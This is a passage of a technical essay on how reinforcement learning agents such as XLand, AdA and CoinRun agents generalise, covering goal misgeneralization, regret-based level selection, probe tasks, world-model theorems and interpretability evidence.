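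Designers can add a missing situation once they know about it. For example, Bauer and colleagues included dead-end rules in XLand 2.0 so that AdA would learn not to trigger every rule it could. AdA practised on tasks where a mistake could ruin the rest of a trial. But an agent that has learned to be careful about combining objects won't necessarily be careful near a ledge.

### A tool that is hardly ever needed

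In AdA's Spacer Tool task, the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting either object or touching it with the player's body destroys it. The solution is to push the objects together with a third one. People solved this task, but AdA didn't. Bauer and colleagues note that XLand extremely rarely requires a player to move one object with another.

The vast majority of AdA's training tasks required lifting, and it had little practice at pushing. In Spacer Tool, lifting the objects it needs destroys them. The same is true in another probe task, Push, Don't Lift, but there the player can push objects with its body. Bauer and colleagues concluded that human demonstrations can't overcome the limits of AdA's task distribution.

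A random test will usually miss such rare situations. Even if AdA's 1,000 test tasks included one like Spacer Tool, failing it would lower the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. It would have almost no effect on the median or the 20th percentile, the figures that Bauer and colleagues usually report.

The methods that select training tasks can make rare situations even rarer. The 2021 XLand agent's filter dropped any task the agent always failed. AdA's prioritised replay would probably have passed over a task like Spacer Tool too. An agent that never earns a reward and never predicts one makes no prediction errors, so the estimated regret stays close to zero.

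### A coin that is always in the same place

In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which is next to a wall at the right end. On every level the generator produces, an agent that learns to run to the right end therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video game levels that always had a coin at the end, then moved the coin to a random place the agents could reach. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

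An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The researchers think the difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it might get stuck. The agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

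Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, even when training had always placed it at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, though not enough to keep them from running past it.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of *CoinRun* agents with the coin placed at random on a growing share of levels, and the agents became less likely to ignore it. More levels without this variation would not have helped, since the original agent already had ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalisation gap.

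*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere, including where it had never seen one. This is probably because running to the end now sometimes missed the coin, so reaching the end and getting the coin no longer earned the same reward.

### Training on the levels that separate two goals

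Designers could fix CoinRun by hand because they knew which two features always occurred together. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether an automatic search can fix this kind of problem when the informative levels are rare rather than absent. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy, such as running to the end, lead to different results. The share of distinguishing levels in the generator's output is α.

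One of its environments is Cheese in the Corner. Suppose α is 1%, so the cheese is in the corner on 99% of levels and somewhere else on the rest, which are the distinguishing levels. If the reward for finding the cheese is 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner, and never finds the cheese anywhere else, has an average regret of only 0.01. Training on random levels therefore does little to change its behavior. But its regret on each distinguishing level is 1, so an adversary that looks for the levels with the highest regret will choose these repeatedly, and the mouse will have to learn to look for the cheese.

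*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a result of this kind and tests it with several practical methods. The adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them in every case except one, which used a particular way of estimating regret in an environment called Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method led the agent to the intended goal when α was 1%, and some also did so at lower values. Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy at some values of α where the regret-based methods succeeded.

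These methods need at least a few distinguishing levels, and the original CoinRun has none (α = 0). A method that only selects levels from the generator's output therefore can't find one, however well it estimates regret. A method that edits levels could create one only if one of its edits moves the coin.

*CoinRun* proposes another remedy, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trains on levels with the coin at the end, then continues to learn on levels where the coin is elsewhere, without reward information for those levels. The researchers report that the agent generalised to the correct goal. But its weights changed on the new kind of level, so its success isn't zero-shot. The designers also had to supply the levels with the coin in other places.

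### Who decides that a task is impossible?

Researchers may remove tasks after generating them, as Stooke and colleagues did with the test tasks on which the final XLand agent earned no reward. Nearly all of these tasks depended on controlling what a co-player held or where it stood. Stooke and colleagues argue that an agent can't make an opponent hold something unless the opponent cooperates, and that the game's physics can make it impossible to put a player on a particular floor.

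The hand-written task with the follower, Make Follow Easy, has the same kind of goal. Because the agent can't see the co-player's goal, it first has to find out that the co-player will follow, for example by moving away and watching. According to Stooke and colleagues, the agent doesn't experiment with other players in this way. It never earned a reward in six of the hand-written tasks, including this one, a harder version with a smaller and higher target floor, and Sheep Herder, where it has to bring the other player to a group of objects.

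Fine-tuning fixed the agent's failure in Make Follow Easy, so the goal was achievable with the agent's body and controls, and the agent had lacked practice. The agent could already affect other players in simpler ways. In the task Tag Fiesta, for example, it earned rewards for keeping co-players off the floor, and it had a gadget that temporarily removes them from the world.

This doesn't prove that any of the excluded tasks was solvable. One of the seven test co-players never moves, so an agent couldn't lead it anywhere. But five were trained agents with their own goals, and a co-player whose goal is to hold the purple sphere might chase an agent that carries the sphere onto the target floor.

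Stooke and colleagues reasonably ask whether a human could solve the task, but people can overlook solutions too. Before the agent built its ramp, someone might have called the pyramid on the raised floor unreachable, like the object misplaced by the physics bug. That object may really have been out of reach, but a missing path isn't enough to show it.

Researchers could instead leave impossible tasks in the test and compare the agent with the best agents available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this in some evaluations that include unsolvable levels, taking the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest return to expect. Nobody then has to inspect the failures and decide which ones count. But a solvable level will look impossible if the comparison agents all fail on it. Fine-tuning has a similar limitation, since it can prove that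 a task is solvable but not that it is impossible.

XLand's final score doesn't measure performance on tasks that depend on getting another player to do something, because the test set no longer includes them. The training filter would have removed these tasks too, since the agent never succeeded at them. An inability to influence other players could therefore keep the relevant tasks out of both the training and the final score. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting the exclusion rule before they see which tasks the agent fails, and by having people or fine-tuned agents attempt the doubtful ones.

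### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

Kirk and colleagues distinguish several ways in which test tasks can differ from training tasks when the tasks vary in known factors, such as the width of a maze and the number of icy cells in it. Suppose an agent trains on mazes 5 to 15 cells wide without ice, and on mazes 5 cells wide with up to three icy cells.

- Interpolation is a test within the range that training covered, such as a new maze 12 cells wide without ice.
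- A new combination puts together values that the agent has met only separately, such as a maze 15 cells wide with three icy cells.
- Extrapolation uses a value outside the training range, such as a maze 25 cells wide.

Procgen's usual test is interpolation, while XLand's unseen games are new combinations of familiar predicates. Spacer Tool is also interpolation if the generator can produce tasks like it, so interpolation isn't always easy. Other cases depend on how researchers describe the tasks:

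| Test | Described as a new combination | Described as extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle of a level | The agent knows coins and the middle of levels, but not a coin in the middle | The coin had only one position in training |
| Raised target without a ramp | The agent knows raised targets and open rooms without ramps, but not a raised target without a ramp | The agent could always walk to the target in training |

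To say that an agent "can extrapolate" is therefore not very informative unless researchers also say which factor they varied and how far.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that a purely procedural approach to benchmark design is "not conducive to progress" in zero-shot generalisation. Researchers who control only the seed can change the number of training levels but can't choose what kind of generalisation to test. Failures are also hard to explain, because a new seed changes many things at once. In CoinRun, for example, no seed would ever have moved the coin, so *Goal Misgeneralization* had to modify the game itself. Varying the coin's position separately then showed that this one factor caused the agent's failure.

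The survey therefore favours benchmarks that combine random generation with factors researchers can set directly. It also recommends more benchmarks in which the reward function varies, as it does in XLand but not within a Procgen game.

### Where should the class end?

One can object that any generator, however varied, leaves out some worlds, and that no agent can succeed in every conceivable world. The agent in CoinRun also had no way to learn that its designers cared about the coin rather than the wall. If they had wanted it to reach the wall, running past the coin would have been correct. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about a mouse in a maze, whose behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if its designers meant it to collect lines rather than gems.

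This is a good defence of the agent, which may have learned as well as its data allowed, but a weaker defence of the conclusion that the agent can collect coins. A high score on levels with the coin at the end supports a claim about such levels, and a broader claim needs broader tests. Researchers should therefore specify which levels their claim covers, ideally before testing.

Hand-written probe tasks can show how an agent performs on tasks the generator can't produce. XLand's probes exposed the problem with chasms, which its 11,746 generated test tasks could not have done. Probes are also easier to interpret, because each was designed to test a particular ability. But the XLand agent's six failures in 42 probe tasks can't be used to estimate its failure rate on any wider class of tasks, because the probes aren't a random sample. The team that built XLand also wrote the probes, so the probes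 cover only problems the team thought of.

Probe tasks are more informative in pairs that differ in one respect. In Find Cube With Teaser, the agent can see a cube but has no direct route to it, and it never earned a reward. It did earn some reward in a similar task where the target was a floor instead of a cube, so the problem can't just be that it always gives up or gets lost on detours. AdA's probe tasks include several pairs in which one version hides the production rules and the other shows them. An agent that fails only when the rules are hidden probably has trouble discovering them, while one that fails both versions may have trouble carrying out the solution. AdA also has "Same signature" tasks, which look identical at the start but have different hidden rules, so an agent can't recognise the right solution from how the task first looks.

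Researchers can also turn a probe into a small task generator. They could generate 1,000 worlds with a chasm, choosing its width and varying everything else at random. The agent's success rate at each width would show the width at which it begins to fail, and success in all 1,000 worlds would put its failure rate in such worlds below about 0.3%. This would combine the controlled variation that Kirk and colleagues recommend with the statistical strength of a large random sample, but it would not reveal a gap that nobody had thought to test.

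## Whether the tested agents meet the theories' conditions

The XLand agent never led its follower to the coloured floor, an achievable goal, so δ = 1 for that goal. This failure alone means the agent does not meet the strictest condition for robust competence, which is in the theorem about agents that achieve every goal up to a given depth. AdA also failed at Spacer Tool, and Procgen agents fail on many solvable mazes.

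None of these agents therefore meets the condition as written. A weaker condition about average performance might still apply to them, but only if they roughly fit the theorem's other premises:

| What the theorem assumes | Procgen agents | XLand agent | AdA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, many goals | Many levels, one goal per game | Worlds and goals both vary | Worlds, goals and rules all vary |
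| Goals with several steps in order | No | No | Only through production rules |
| The agent sees the whole state | Nearly, in many games | No | No |
| The agent can always get back to any state | In few games | Roughly | Not within a trial |

### One environment, many goals

The proof in *General agents contain world models* uses changes in the agent's goal, and the resulting changes in its first move, to infer facts about the environment. A Procgen agent's goal never changes, so this method can't be applied to it. Procgen's varied levels are closer to the distribution shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

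The theorem requires an agent to cope with every goal in one world. In XLand, researchers could keep one world and its co-players fixed and change only the agent's goal, but Stooke and colleagues matched DeepMind's test games with test worlds at random. The 1,678 pairs therefore spread the goals over many worlds, and a good score shows only that the agent copes with typical goals in typical worlds.

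A closer test would put the agent in one world and give it each of the 212 predicates as a goal in turn. The co-players should stand still, because if a co-player has a memory, its next move depends on what it has seen, and the environment's state has to include the contents of that memory, which the agent can't observe.

### What an average return of 585 implies

XLand's normalised scores do not bound δ, because they compare the agent only with other trained agents. The average return of 585 on the 42 probe tasks is more useful.

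The agent scores zero on an attempt if it never satisfies its goal, and at most 900 otherwise. An average of 585 therefore means that it satisfied its goal at some point in at least 65% of attempts, averaged over the tasks. It scored zero in six of the 42 tasks, so that share can't exceed 36/42, or 86%.

Nobody knows how often the best possible agent would succeed, but the average δ would be at most 35% even if it always did. The average is at least 1/42, or 2.4%, because the XLand agent failed completely on at least one solvable task. If all six tasks on which it failed completely are solvable, the average is at least 14%.

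The return can't narrow this range, because it also depends on how quickly the agent reaches its goal. Suppose one agent always reaches its goal after 315 steps and keeps it satisfied for the remaining 585. Another reaches it immediately in 65% of its attempts, keeping it satisfied for all 900 steps, and never reaches it in the rest. Both have an average return of 585. If the goal is to reach a rewarding state eventually, which is how the theorem would express it, δ is 0 for the first agent and 0.35 for the second. To tell them apart, researchers would have to report how often the agent succeeds as well as for how long.

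### Goals without a sequence

An XLand goal picks out a set of states, and joining options with "or" only makes the set larger. The goal therefore has depth 1, where the theorem's error bound is undefined because it involves division by zero. The theorem about myopic agents doesn't apply either, since it covers only goals that the agent must meet at the next step, and XLand gives the agent two minutes.

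In a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, random movement eventually reaches every state with probability 1. The theorem sets no time limit, so random movement is optimal for every goal of the form "eventually reach one of these states". An agent that knows nothing about its environment and moves randomly would therefore have δ = 0 on these goals.

Random play does badly in XLand because an attempt lasts only 900 steps and the agent misses a reward on each step before it succeeds. The deadline makes the goals hard, and the theorem doesn't cover deadlines. We could add a clock to the environment's state, but then the agent could no longer return to earlier states, because no action turns the clock back.

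AdA's production rules come closer to a sequence, because an object can serve as a record that an earlier step happened. If a chain of four rules plus the final goal counts as a depth of 5, the error bound for a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time is √(0.5/4), or about 0.35. By comparison, always guessing a probability of 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5.

But for transitions that are certain or impossible, the bound is zero at any depth above 1. Production rules fit this case, since a rule always takes effect when its condition becomes true. So in principle, a few shallow bets could reveal which rules an agent knows.

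Neither version of XLand can express such a bet, which offers the agent a choice between two sequences. Goals in the 2021 version can contain "or" but no sequences, while XLand 2.0 has rules that create sequences but no "or" in its goals. Other agents would be easier to test. Richens and colleagues list several that can follow new instructions in linear temporal logic without further training, and the theorem's goals are written in this same formal language for the order of events.

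### Hidden information and irreversible moves

The original theorem also requires the agent to see the whole state and to choose its actions without randomness. The XLand agent meets neither condition because it has a first-person view, doesn't know its co-players' goals, and draws its actions at random from the probabilities its network produces.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops both requirements. XLand fits this version surprisingly well in one respect, because its agent, like those in the proof, can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. But the proof sets no time limit, whereas a bet on 50 attempts in XLand would leave 18 steps, or 2.4 seconds, for each attempt.

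The bets also require the agent to return to the same situation repeatedly. In Procgen's Maze, the mouse can retrace its steps until it finds the cheese, which ends the level. In Miner, dirt the agent has dug away doesn't come back. Returning is easier in XLand, where the agent can walk from any part of the playing area to any other, and the tagging gadget undoes some mistakes by sending an object back to its starting position.

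In XLand 2.0, a production rule destroys its ingredients, so the agent may get only one attempt per trial. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists coping with irreversibility among the abilities its tasks require. But the reset at the end of each trial restores everything. If we treated a whole episode as the environment and allowed unlimited trials, the agent could always return to any state reachable from the start, though it would sometimes have to wait up to 40 seconds for a second attempt.

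### A test with growing worlds

The theorem about ever larger environments depends on how an agent's successes grow with its environment, which no test of fixed size can check. Researchers could get closer by testing one agent in a series of increasingly large environments.

Loop-free mazes would be a simple choice. Researchers could train an agent on mazes up to 10 cells wide, fix its weights, and test it on 1,000 new mazes at each of several larger sizes, with random starting cells and exits. The time limit would have to grow with the maze, and two moves per cell would be enough, since the wall-follower can solve every maze within that limit.

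The theorem compares the agent with policies that repeat a single action, such as always moving up. About half of the possible passages between neighbouring cells are open in a large loop-free maze, so this policy gets about one cell further on average before it hits a wall. In a maze L cells wide, it therefore finds the exit in roughly 1/L² of attempts. The results for two agents might look like this:

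| Maze size | Always moving up | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.25% | 24% | 58% |
| 40 × 40 | 0.06% | 6% | 57% |
| 80 × 80 | 0.016% | 1.5% | 56% |

Agent A is far better than B in small mazes, but its success rate falls by a factor of four each time the width doubles, as does that of an agent that always moves up. A maze of width L has about L⁴ pairs of starting cell and exit, so the number of pairs on which A succeeds grows as L², while B's grows almost as fast as L⁴. If these trends continued forever, only B would count as more robust than an agent that repeats one action.

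The experiment couldn't show that they would continue, since B might collapse at 160 × 160. The maze size at which a curve bends could still be informative. AdA's memory covers about 1,800 steps, and following the left wall through a 31 × 31 maze can take 1,920. If an agent with that much memory began to fail at about this size, it might be forgetting where it had been. A flat curve wouldn't prove that an agent keeps a map, because the wall-follower would score 100% at every size.

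This test would suit XLand better than Procgen. A Procgen agent sees the whole level in a picture 64 pixels wide, so in an 80 × 80 maze each cell would be less than a pixel across. XLand's first-person view works in a world of any size.

### Recovering a world model from an imperfect agent

Richens and colleagues also tested whether their method still works when an agent breaks the worst-case condition. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

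The method used a simplified bet in which the agent chooses between making a transition happen ten times in a row and making it fail k times in a row. If the transition has a probability of 0.7, ten successes in a row have a probability of 2.8%, two failures 9%, and three failures 2.7%, so a well-informed agent switches to the ten successes when k reaches 3. The method estimates the probability P by placing the switch halfway between 2 and 3 and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5, which gives 0.72.

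At every amount of experience and every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities quite accurately. The table shows the average error for some of the depths they tried:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
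| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The researchers also found, for each agent, the greatest depth at which its average regret stayed at 4%. Like the worst-case bound, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth.

For a given amount of experience, deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. The remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in the agents' own models of the world. If an agent visits all states equally often, 10,000 steps give it about 100 tries at each combination of state and action. Estimating a 20% probability from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the remaining error of 0.031. With 500 steps, the agent gets only five tries and the expected error is about 0.13, compared with 0.155 in the experiment. This fits another of Richens and colleagues' results, which is that if an agent acts almost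 optimally according to its own model, the theorem's method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

However, each of these agents learned a model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model using only the actions of an agent that has one, even if the agent sometimes fails badly. It doesn't show that an agent trained without a model would develop one at the same average regret. Nayebi's theorem about average performance addresses that question, but it requires low regret on bets about transitions. The XLand agent's average δ of between 2.4% and 35% comes from 42 tasks, none of which is such a bet.

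### Evidence from inside the agents

An agent may have knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show, for example if it has a good model but plans badly. Researchers can then look for that knowledge in its network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

Stooke and colleagues tested whether the XLand agent represents facts about the game, such as whether it is holding an object. They used a Kohonen network, which arranges the agent's recorded activations on a flat map so that similar patterns end up close together, and checked whether regions of the map matched these facts. They counted a fact as represented if the map identified it with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy when the fact is true and the accuracy when it is false, so guessing scores 50%.

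The map showed whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although the agent receives no reward as input. It also showed whether the attempt had just begun and whether the agent was holding something. But it didn't show the truth of all the predicates in the goal. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly tracks the option it is pursuing.

Some of this is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent's input already signals whether it is holding an object. During training, the network also received the correct answers about which of its goal's predicates were true. A rewarding state is just a combination of these predicates, so the map shows that the network can still recognise such states in new tasks, but not that it learned to do so from rewards alone. The passing of time is a better example of something the network learned on its own, because the input includes no clock.

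The same problem affects a demonstration in which the agent seems to change its mind. It has three options and starts by trying to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. After about 2.5 seconds it sees a yellow sphere. Its estimated return for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rises sharply, and it does that instead. Stooke and colleagues think this hints at intentional decisions. But the goal-attention module compares options by design, so the demonstration doesn't show that an agent must develop such a module to be competent.

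A world model in the theorem's sense must also predict what an action will lead to, so recognising the current state isn't enough. An agent can know that a sphere is near a cube without knowing what will happen if it throws the sphere. AdA's built-in model looks ahead, but it doesn't predict the state of the world, so it couldn't simulate the world either.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence than Stooke and colleagues' map, which shows only which activations occur in which situations. The researchers studied an agent with no built-in model or planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. They trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's later actions from its activations, including which way it would push a box off a given square.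 Together these predictions formed a plan for the level. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the plan was influencing its actions.

Because researchers train classifiers of this kind on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the classifier, as Richens and colleagues point out. The Sokoban researchers' changes to the activations make it much less likely that the knowledge is in the classifier. The network's design may also have helped, since the network repeats its computation several times before each move and arranges its memory like the board.

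Sokoban also violates the theorem's conditions, because the agent always has the same kind of goal and cannot get a box out of a corner. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a world model, so an agent that does not meet them may still have one.

### Could a look-up table explain the scores?

The largest version of AdA has over 500 million parameters. At 32 bits each, 500 million parameters take up 16 billion bits. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, so storing even one bit per step would take about six times that much space. A network of this size also couldn't store one bit for each of the 25 billion tasks in the larger pool of the task-pool experiment.

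A table of short recipes would take up much less space. If AdA spent at least 2,250 steps on each task, as in the task-pool experiment, it practised at most about 44 million tasks, which leaves 360 bits of the network's capacity for each. Identifying one task among 44 million takes about 25 bits. If there were 16 possible rules, listing four of them in order would take another 16 bits. The network could therefore hold a recipe for every task it practised, provided it also had general skills for moving around and handling objects. But AdA's results on held-out tasks make such a table unlikely to be the main explanation, because the table would have no recipes for new combinations of goal and rules.

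It is harder to rule out that the 2021 agent learned a collection of routines. Its 10¹⁸ goals all use the same 212 predicates. An agent with neither a look-up table nor a model of the world to plan with could still achieve a great many new goals by combining routines, one for making each predicate true.

We would expect an agent like this to fail at Spacer Tool, as AdA did. If its routine for bringing two objects together involves lifting them, it destroys them. But a planner that had never learned what pushing does would also fail.

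The demonstration with three cubes is better evidence. A planner could have worked out that the purple cube belongs in the middle, but Stooke and colleagues describe the XLand agent as stumbling on an arrangement that worked. This suggests that it had routines for moving cubes and could recognise success, but hadn't planned the arrangement.
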